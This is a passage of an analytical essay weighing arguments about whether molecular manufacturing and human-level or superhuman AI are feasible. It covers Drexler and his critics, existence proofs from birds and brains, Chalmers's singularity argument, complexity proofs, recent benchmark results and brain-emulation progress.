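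Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) ranged widely over what such machinery might do. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued more cautiously for a narrower range of machines. The factories in that book work in a vacuum and are made largely of stiff, diamond-like solids. Belts and arms carry reactive molecules to a workpiece and press them into place so that a chosen bond forms, a process he calls mechanosynthesis. He calculated that the factories could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (a tenth of a billionth of a metre) and assemble a kilogram of product in under three hours.

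Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) contains a version of the speed calculation. If a belt moves at 10 centimetres a second and carries one part every nanometre, 100 million parts pass a given point each second. Drexler cuts this to 1 million to allow for the rest of the system. He concludes that a factory a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. Each device would perform a billion operations in that time, so the estimate works only if those operations can supply at least as much material as the factory contains per device.

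Errors also limit the design. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe the smallest assembler Drexler proposed, which would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms and fit in a cube 100 nanometres wide. They report that it could tolerate one error in every 100 million operations. If each operation adds one atom, a copy would contain 0.2 errors on average, and about 82 per cent of copies would have none. At one error per million operations, the average would be 20, and almost no copy would be perfect.

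### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, thought such operations could never work. In a September 2001 Scientific American article, which Freitas and Merkle quote, he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

Smalley had two main objections. Rintamaki (2024), a supporter of Drexler who was planning experiments of his own, summarizes them in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* as fat fingers and sticky fingers. A chemical reaction involves about ten atoms in a tiny space. Smalley assumed that a machine would need a separate finger to control each atom, and argued that the fingers wouldn't fit because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that an atom would bond to the finger holding it, so the machine couldn't release it in the right place.

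Drexler replied that his machines would hold a reactive molecule by one end and bring its other end to the right place, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction, so they wouldn't need a finger for every atom. To answer the objection that atoms would stick to the fingers, he cited experiments in which scientists had placed single atoms. He has also complained that Smalley attacked a machine that could make anything, although *Engines of Creation* had said that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

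Drexler and Smalley debated again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could carry out precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and could never make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler answered that his advanced factories would contain no enzymes and would move molecules mechanically instead of letting them drift through a liquid. Smalley didn't believe pushing two molecules together would make them react as intended. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating machines.

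Mechanically placing even one atom refutes the claim that atoms always stick, but it doesn't show that a reliable operation exists for each step in building a machine, as Drexler needs. Smalley, though, took on the much harder task of showing that no such set of operations exists, and he couldn't do that by objecting to one idea of how the machinery would work. Freitas and Merkle present his verdict alongside his remark, made 11 months earlier, that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

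### Heat and surface forces

The physicist Richard Jones raised a more careful objection in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). He accepted that molecular machines can exist, since living cells are full of them, but he thought Drexler had chosen the wrong kind. At this scale, heat constantly shakes every part, and surfaces attract one another strongly. The soft, wet machinery in cells exploits both effects, while Drexler's rigid gears and bearings would have to work in spite of them.

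Drexler devotes a chapter of *Nanosystems* to the shaking. The basic calculation treats a machine's arm as a spring. If its stiffness is *s*, heat moves its tip about by a typical distance of

σ = √(*kT*/*s*),

where *k* is again Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. On average, then, it would point at the right atom.

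But a factory needs large errors to be rare, even if the average error is small. Suppose an operation fails whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off target along one axis. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, that would happen about once in a million operations, which is too often for the minimal assembler. At 25 newtons per metre, it would happen about once in a hundred trillion. Stiff enough parts can therefore overcome the shaking, which is why Drexler relies on diamond-like solids. But if the arm's stiffness turned out to be only 4 newtons per metre, it would miss about once in 500 attempts.

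Surface forces are harder to deal with. The atoms on the surface of a tiny crystal have fewer neighbours than those inside it, and may rearrange themselves into a shape that the designer didn't intend. Parts may also snap together or waste energy as they slide. Drexler calculated surface stability, friction and energy loss in *Nanosystems*, and Rintamaki thinks the book answers Jones's criticisms very rigorously. But the answers depend on models of parts that nobody has made, and one way to find out whether a surface rearranges itself is to make it and examine it.

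Designers have also had to allow for effects that hardly matter in larger machines. Works in Progress reports that electrons can jump across gaps of up to three nanometres, so wires in a molecular computer can't run too close together. A cosmic ray that knocks one atom out of place does no harm to a car but might disable a molecular gear, so these machines would need spare parts or some means of repair. Engineers can plan for these two known problems, but nobody knows how many similar ones remain.

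In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council considered the question in *A Matter of Size*, a review of federal nanotechnology research. The committee found that people could make theoretical calculations about molecular manufacturing but could not reliably predict the range of chemical reactions, error rates, speeds or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the abstract models to demonstrations.

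Drexler later said that the National Academy of Sciences, to which the council belongs, had made a favourable preliminary assessment. It was favourable in that the committee didn't call his factories impossible and wanted experiments. But the committee also thought that nobody could yet predict speed or accuracy with confidence, which counts against his method because a lower bound on either is a prediction.

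### Nordmann on technical possibility

To explain why prediction might be so difficult, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience*, starts from the physicist Werner Heisenberg's idea of a closed theory. A closed theory, such as Newton's mechanics, has reached its final form and is true wherever its concepts apply. But people have to find out case by case where those concepts apply.

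Physicists developed these theories for simple systems under careful control. But objects a few nanometres across lie between the everyday and quantum worlds, and many of their properties interact at once. Nordmann argues that researchers have no theory made for this scale that predicts an object's properties from its structure. So they stretch theories made for other purposes. One researcher might explain the current through a molecule with quantum chemistry and another with ordinary electrical engineering, without either thinking the other wrong.

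Theories stretched in this way partly explain what worked, but they don't show where control will fail. Nordmann says they offer only general prohibitions on that question. People then treat everything at the nanoscale as possible unless a known law rules it out. He objects that this makes the notion of technical possibility "hardly more substantial than that of logical possibility". Something is logically possible if its description doesn't contradict itself, such as a cow jumping over the moon. Known laws rule out the cow's jump, but an engineer can't use them to determine which of the remaining ideas will work under real conditions.

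Nordmann thinks this causes practical problems. Researchers might study an effect for years before discovering that it will never be robust enough to use in a device. Since scientific papers mostly describe successes, outsiders hear little about the struggle to control these materials, and the public and perhaps research funders come to expect too much. One of his examples is carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. Companies had manufactured them for years, yet researchers still complained that no two batches were alike.

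Nordmann (2010), in *Enhancing Material Nature*, adds that an appeal to the laws of nature can make a radical project look modest. Those laws would permit a world quite unlike the one in which life evolved, so someone who promises only to follow them can propose to remake almost anything and still claim to be working with nature. He finds researchers reluctant to distinguish what is physically possible from what is technically possible, because blurring the two lets them promise so much.

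This is a sound objection to anyone who stops at step 2. Works in Progress comes close to doing so when it notes that nanotechnologists' proposals don't seem to break any law of nature and quotes Deutsch's claim that only ignorance could stand in the way. But the article also concedes that many details remain to be worked out and that nanotechnology may run into limits nobody has noticed.

A detailed calculation is stronger evidence that a machine could work than the mere absence of a physical law against it, because the calculation could have shown that the machine would fail. Tsiolkovsky could have found that no known metal was light enough for a rocket. Drexler could have found that heat would make his arms miss their targets, and his calculations do show this for arms made of soft materials. He also keeps to stiff solids in a vacuum, partly to avoid the unpredictability that Nordmann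 describes, and hopes that well-tested theories will apply there. If he succeeds, it doesn't matter that most nanoscale objects are unpredictable, because his factories wouldn't contain them.

Careful design can keep poorly understood physics out of the finished factories, but engineers would still have to deal with it while developing them. According to the Open Philanthropy notes, Drexler distinguishes between soft nanotechnology, which works in liquids, and the hard kind in *Nanosystems*. Soft devices are fairly simple to make but difficult to design. Nobody can make hard ones yet, though they are simple to design. He proposes to begin with protein-like machines in water, use them to build stiffer ones, and gradually remove the water. Engineers would therefore have to master soft machines, whose behavior is hard to predict, before they could build the hard ones.

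Engineers sometimes solve problems that they can't predict or fully explain. The engines of the Saturn V moon rocket suffered from violent pressure waves in the burning fuel. In the early 1960s the designers had no theory for preventing these waves, so they fixed the fault largely by trial and error. Nordmann doesn't claim that molecular manufacturing will fail, and he admits in a footnote that his request for a clear account of the limits may be impossible to meet for now, since people lack the theories needed to state them.

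### What people have built so far

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. They arranged the atoms on a nickel surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine needle can detect and drag single atoms. Nordmann notes that enthusiasts took the picture of the letters as proof that people could now move atoms at will, though he thinks it also shows how difficult such control is. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms rested on the cold metal without strong chemical bonds to hold them together.

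A Japanese group came closer to Drexler's proposal in 2003. They used a related instrument, an atomic force microscope, to remove single atoms from a silicon surface and put others back by mechanical force alone, at 78 degrees above absolute zero. Silicon atoms bond strongly to their neighbours, so this was real mechanosynthesis. Rintamaki therefore considers their paper one of the most important in the field.

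Progress towards solid, three-dimensional objects has been slow. In 2008 supporters of Drexler published a theoretical set of tools for building diamond in this way. When Rintamaki reviewed the field in 2024, he knew of no published experiment that directly followed it up. In 2016 a Dutch team stored about a kilobyte of data by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. This required controlling thousands of positions, but only on a flat surface. Papers from 2021 and 2023 propose ways of stacking atoms vertically, but both are theoretical.

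In 2025, researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies described a new technique in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. In earlier experiments, nobody could be sure how the atoms at the tip of the microscope's needle were arranged. The researchers fixed specially made molecules to a silicon surface and used them both to image the tip and to react with it. This let the team repeatedly pull hydrogen atoms off the tip, which is useful for building things, but the operation removes only one atom at a time.

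Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to molecular manufacturing: a mechanically driven reaction, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. He considers only the first clearly achieved, and says that no motor has been built by mechanosynthesis.

Chemists have made far larger structures by letting molecules assemble themselves in water. In *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, Drexler and Pamlin (2013) show one with about half a million atoms, which they say is quick and cheap to make. That same year, Drexler wrote that atomically precise structures had grown from about a dozen atoms to about a million in a century. These materials are soft, though, and Drexler expects that a machine made from them would wobble too much to position small molecules accurately, so he sees them as a starting point.

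Speed is as much of a problem as size. According to Works in Progress, a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while laboratory equipment adds one every two and a half minutes. Drexler's reduced estimate of 1 million operations a second is half a million times the ribosome's rate. A microscope that placed one carbon atom every second would need about 1.6 million billion years to build a gram of diamond. If each device placed one atom at a time at Drexler's speed, a factory would need about five million billion devices, of a kind nobody has yet built, working at once to assemble a kilogram in under three hours.

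### Hanson on speed

The economist Robin Hanson largely agrees with Drexler about the physics, and expects little in *Nanosystems* to be very wrong. But in his 2013 Overcoming Bias blog post, *My Critique Of Drexler*, he points out that knowing what physical law allows engineers to build is little help in predicting how soon people will be able to build it. He compares progress to a hike across a wide landscape of intermediate technologies.

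Hanson says the same physics is consistent with very different histories. Technology might keep improving at its present rate for a few more centuries and then reach the limits Drexler calculated, or progress might slow to a tenth of that rate and continue for millennia. Drexler's later writing assumes that the factories will arrive rather suddenly, and Hanson finds no argument for this except that they would work quickly once built. He observes that jet aircraft can circle the world in days, but the first industrial nation still couldn't take over the world.

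Supporters have often moved from a calculation to a date without explaining how one leads to the other. MIT Technology Review's 1997 article *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* reported that computer models gave assurance that molecular manufacturing broke no physical law, and put its products "a few decades away". In the preface to his 2013 report with Drexler, Dennis Pamlin wrote that the only remaining questions were how far-reaching the revolution would be and how fast it would come. He expected it in less than a generation, perhaps in a few decades. Open Philanthropy's brief investigation, by contrast, found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

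Drexler has generally been more careful about dates. According to Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* (2014), he told an audience that nobody knew how long it would take to develop these technologies, and that policymakers shouldn't rely on them. In 2015 he didn't expect molecular factories within ten years, though he thought a well-organized research effort might possibly build them in that time. He does make a claim about the long run in *Drexler's Law*, where he writes that "physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law". He can't derive this generalization about history from calculations of what a factory could do once built.

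Hanson's own guess was that people had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and that the rest would take another one to three centuries. At a constant pace, his percentages imply between 63 and 243 more years. He asked to hear from experts.

The percentages are hard to check, because nobody knows how much work remains on an unbuilt machine. The pace could also change if governments spent far more on the research or if machines took over the work. When Goddard's rocket flew for two and a half seconds in 1926, 23 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, an observer using Hanson's method might well have estimated that reaching orbit would take centuries. The first satellite reached orbit 31 years later, after governments had begun to pay for long-range missiles.

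## Arguing from what nature has already built

Drexler had to rely on calculation because nobody has ever seen a factory like the ones in *Nanosystems*. Some technologies have better evidence because something in nature already does what they are meant to do. Birds fly, the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, and brains think. An existence proof from nature draws two inferences from such an example. The first is that, since a natural system does X, the laws of nature permit X. The second is that, since the laws permit X, engineers can build something that does it too.

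The first inference is about as safe as scientific reasoning gets. If we know only that no known law forbids X, an undiscovered law or an unnoticed consequence of known laws might still rule it out. A working example removes both doubts and settles step 2. It also shows what resources are enough. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so thinking as well as a person can't require more than that.

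The second inference is riskier. Engineers may be unable to copy the natural method, which may have taken billions of years to evolve. Whether the inference holds also depends heavily on how narrowly X is defined. Biologists have known since the 1880s that bacteria in the roots of peas and beans turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure. In 1913 the German company BASF opened a factory that also made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, but at several hundred degrees and about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Engineers therefore took about thirty years to turn nitrogen into ammonia, but after 140 years industry still can't do it at ordinary temperature and pressure.

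The ribosome, one of the natural machines behind Drexler's 1981 proposal, is a similarly limited example. It joins amino acids in the order genetic instructions specify, which proves that a molecular machine can build to specification. But it works in water, uses a standard set of about twenty amino acids and makes roughly one mistake in every few thousand amino acids it adds. The factories Drexler later proposed would have to work in a vacuum and make far fewer mistakes.

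### Birds and aircraft

Enthusiasts for thinking machines often cite the history of flight. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had clearly shown flight to be possible before people mastered it. He thought animal intelligence should give engineers the same confidence about building thinking machines.

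In October 1903 Simon Newcomb, one of America's leading astronomers, wrote that the flight of birds did not prove that people could fly, because a machine would also have to carry the dead weight of its operator. He had argued in 1901 that a practical flying machine would need some new metal or force.

Newcomb had a sound reason to worry about size. If a bird doubled in every dimension, its wings would have four times the area but its body would weigh eight times as much, so each square metre of wing would have to carry twice the weight. Lift is proportional to wing area and to the square of speed, so the bird would have to fly about 1.4 (√2) times as fast and would need about 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. A bird ten times as long would need 3.2 times as much.

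This calculation shows how powerful and light an engine has to be, but it doesn't rule out building one. Petrol engines were already improving quickly. On 17 December 1903, two months after Newcomb's article, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

The Wright brothers used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust, a division that George Cayley had proposed in 1799, whereas a bird's wings provide both. But Wilbur had noticed that buzzards twist their wingtips to regain their balance, and the brothers controlled their aircraft in a similar way. They chose the shape of the wings after testing some 200 small models in a wind tunnel.

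Newcomb was right that birds didn't prove that a machine could carry a person through the air, but he was wrong to think that engineers were far from building one. He couldn't have judged how close they were by looking at birds, because people had watched birds fly for thousands of years without learning how to do it themselves.

### Chalmers's two arguments from the brain

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides Good's argument into stages so that critics can say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", people will build AI within centuries, AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades of that.

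He gives two arguments for the first stage, and both start from the brain. The premises of the emulation argument are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulated brain would be an AI. He defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

Many of the traditional objections to machine minds don't undermine this argument. Penrose thinks brains depend on quantum processes that no computer can reproduce, but Chalmers answers that engineers might build artificial systems that use those processes. Searle thinks a machine could behave exactly like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside and measures intelligence only by behaviour, since machines that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He takes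 more seriously the possibility that something non-physical affects the brain. He sees little evidence for it but doesn't consider the matter settled.

The existence of brains is not enough to show that people will be able to emulate one. Chalmers argues that computers can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, and that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. The first claim supports step 3, feasibility in principle. But simulating every atom in a brain would take an impractical amount of computing power, so researchers must learn which details they can leave out. Whether they will learn this is part of step 4, where Chalmers relies on past progress continuing.

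Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, deny even the first reason. They argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model, computational or otherwise, can capture. They also reject the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, roughly Deutsch's claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical object.

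A brain could be hard to predict and still be possible to emulate. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year, yet computer models produce realistic weather. An emulated brain would likewise only need to behave as a person might, which is easier than predicting what one particular person will do. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to show that models can't produce even typical human behaviour.

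Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, people can do it too, before long. He expects engineers to be much faster because they can plan, whereas evolution works without foresight. A critic could reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers accepts that critics could deny that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which for him also excludes extraordinary luck, but he thinks that it did.

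A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, a lack of desire to create them, and active prevention. He does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost trivial. For instance, if researchers never find out how to build AI, his first premise is false, but there has been no defeater.

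He is less strict about resources. He says a shortage could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity, and that the difference doesn't matter for his purposes. It does matter for a forecast, because if building AI takes more computing power than people will ever have, the first reading leaves his conclusion true but useless for predicting what will happen.

The brain's existence also doesn't prove that anything more intelligent than a person is possible. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had just reached the upper limit of intelligence, and that people can usually improve a program or a learning method once it works. The final stage of his argument assumes that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. As evidence, he argues that Alan Turing's ability was only fairly modestly above an average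 person's, yet his work led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. These are reasonable grounds for expecting progress beyond the human level, but weaker than an existence proof.

### How lucky evolution may have been

Shulman and Bostrom found a problem with inferring from our own existence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wondered about the question would live on a planet where it had appeared. They would find that evolution had produced their ancestors whether this was nearly certain or extremely improbable. This is called an observation selection effect.

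Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Imagine that God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who actually exists. You would be certain to be in one of those rooms after heads but have only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours tails by a hundred to one, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

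Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should be almost certain that intelligence evolves on more than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, since easier evolution would produce far more observers. But the assumption also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many people like them must become certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we cannot infer from our existence how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we need other evidence.

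Other animals provide some evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. No selection effect guarantees that we would find these animals, so they suggest that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever brains was not extraordinarily hard. However, these animals may still share some lucky inheritance from that ancestor, and none of them reached human intelligence.

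The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in order, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the fraction that have succeeded by time *t* is

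(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which might have remained habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence required seven hard steps, only about a fifth of the planets that produced it would have done so as early as Earth did. If it required twenty, little more than 1 per cent would have. Under the model, a long series of hard steps is therefore unlikely, and it is especially unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

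This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow Hanson's example of people who have an hour to pick several locks, where we hear only from those who succeed. In those successful attempts, a lock that normally takes a million years would seem to have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. The evolution of human intelligence could therefore still have required one extremely improbable step.

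Even if evolution wasn't especially lucky, rerunning it on a computer would be very expensive. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all the world's insects at about 10²⁴, and raise this to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then require

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations a second.

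Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to repeat evolution's work range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the models are. The fastest computer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶, and a century of growth at the recent rate would have raised that only to about the bottom of the range. Engineers could skip some of evolution's work, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. This could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that would be enough.

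Engineers wouldn't have to rerun evolution to create intelligence if they were clever enough to find a shorter way, but the fact that evolution produced intelligence doesn't show that they are. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone with enough confidence in AI researchers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

### A proof that learning from people is too hard

Another shortcut is to let a machine learn from examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that this can't work in practice. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation, and therefore that an algorithm that behaves like a person exists, but they deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time.

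They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method that anyone ever invents. She draws examples of situations, each paired with something a person might do there. From these she has to produce a program *A*, no longer than her computer's memory allows. In a situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of human-like behaviours and *B* the set of all possible behaviours. A random guess is human-like with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|, and Dr Ingenia's program has to satisfy

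Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *n* measures the length of description the situations need. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr Ingenia needs only a similarly small chance of success.

The proof links her task to one that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. The input is a stream of examples labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. Whether that program beat chance would show which case was true, so her method would quickly solve a problem that nearly all specialists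 believe has no fast solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's task is intractable. The resources it requires grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations that no real project could complete it. They call today's systems "decoys" that seem human until someone tests them rigorously, and predict that even improved systems will go wrong in exponentially many situations.

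In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the data as examples of what people do. But to solve Hirahara's problem, Dr Ingenia's method must work on any data that a fast program can generate, including data that no person would produce. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. A fast method might still be able to learn human behaviour.

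Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train image-recognition programs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, but programs have classified them well since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

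Those image programs succeeded partly because their designers had built in assumptions that suit photographs. To prove that human behaviour can't be learned, someone would first have to describe it precisely in mathematical terms, then show that no built-in assumptions could make it learnable. Guerzhoy considers whether the argument could be repaired by noting that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. He answers that it's far from obvious that people can do this in their heads, and that the data might include their written steps or the program they were following. He claims only that nobody has proved human-level AI impossible, not that it is achievable.

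This objection defeats the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues may still be right that human behaviour is too hard to learn, but they would need evidence about human behaviour itself.

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a broader case against such arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Results about intractability usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard, but programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Engineers can also use more computing power or change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they mark the floor so that robots don't have to see as well as people.

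Branwen was answering critics who thought that complexity would keep machines from far surpassing people. One of them, the technologist Ramez Naam, suggested that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a mind only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself. His point about approximate answers doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem only requires Dr Ingenia to do barely better than chance. His point about worst cases does apply to their theorem, and is similar to Guerzhoy's.

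### What benchmark scores can refute

AI systems have meanwhile become much better at tests that were meant to be hard for them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best system scored about 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

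Scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, have risen similarly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The research group Epoch AI corrected the problems between those dates, so the two figures come from slightly different tests.

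Landgrebe and Smith reject this kind of evidence. They argue that leading benchmarks are unreliable because test questions leak into the training data, the tests are badly made, and companies train their systems to score well. They have a point about some benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified during training. It also found that at least 59 per cent of the 138 problems it checked had faulty tests. But those tests rejected correct answers, which would have made the models look worse than they were.

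Leaked questions are also a poor explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 results, since the foundation checks scores on puzzles it doesn't publish. But the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

These results refute the claim that learning from data could never produce a machine that solves unfamiliar puzzles or research-level mathematics. They don't refute the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which is about matching human behaviour across every kind of situation. A benchmark covers a small range of tasks and rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them. Even if the theorem's proof were sound, it would barely weaken the singularity argument, because Good's machine has to design better machines and could do that without behaving like a person.

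Researchers who study learning also find large differences between AI systems and people. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI can teach us about the mind, accepts that AI works but calls the systems profoundly different from human minds in how they are trained and function. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) argues that they still cannot learn as people do, and proposes a design that would combine learning by observation with learning by acting. If machines do reach human-level intelligence, they may differ from brains as much as the Wrights' aircraft differed from a buzzard.

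### Copying a brain directly

Brain emulation would be much closer to the natural example, but progress has been slow even for one of the simplest brains. In 1986 the biologist John White and his colleagues published a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Forty years later, researchers have simulated parts of its nervous system and some of its movements, but nobody has produced a full emulation that the field accepts.

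A laptop can simulate 302 simple neurons, so computing power isn't the obstacle. The map shows which neurons touch but leaves out much of how they affect one another. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one by one and recorded which others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch.

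Larger maps have still arrived quickly. In October 2024 the international group FlyWire published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The model correctly predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This suggests that a wiring map can explain some behaviour without a detailed account of every cell.

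In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. But the map covers only the brain, and a fly's leg movements depend heavily on a separate nerve cord. The simulated brain steered movement routines that programmers had supplied, so the demonstration falls well short of simulating a complete fly.

In mammals, researchers have mapped only a small piece of the brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. That volume is roughly a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and a millionth of a person's. Later that year, a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about nine million neurons, as many as in a mouse's whole cortex. They had no map of one animal's connections, so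 they generated the wiring from statistics. The simulation ran about thirty times slower than a real brain.

A complete emulation of a person would be an AI in Chalmers's sense, but making it more accurate would not make it more intelligent. Chalmers therefore thinks that emulation alone can't lead to AI+. Emulated researchers running on fast computers might find another route to AI+, or people might learn enough from the emulation to improve on the brain's design.

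## Whether every possible technology will eventually be obtained

A complete emulation of a human brain may be a long way off, but many people would say that someone will manage it eventually if research continues. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured more generally that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this version of step 4 the technological completion conjecture.

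The conjecture covers capabilities and leaves open which devices will provide them. In the 1930s airships carried passengers across the Atlantic, and aeroplanes do so now. The conjecture can be true even if the great airships never return, because people can still cross an ocean by air. The conjecture also doesn't predict what people will do with a capability, and Bostrom points out that they may never use it. He doesn't explain how to tell which capabilities are basic or important, though, so a defender could dismiss a counterexample by calling it unimportant.

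Popular versions tend to omit these limits. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, extends the claim to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. An earlier version in the entry's edit history included the qualifier "important basic".

Bostrom also gives a weaker version, in which people will probably obtain most of these capabilities if development continues on a broad front. Suppose there are 100 of them and civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of obtaining each. On average it would obtain 95, but if the chances are independent, the probability of obtaining all 100 is only about 0.6 per cent.

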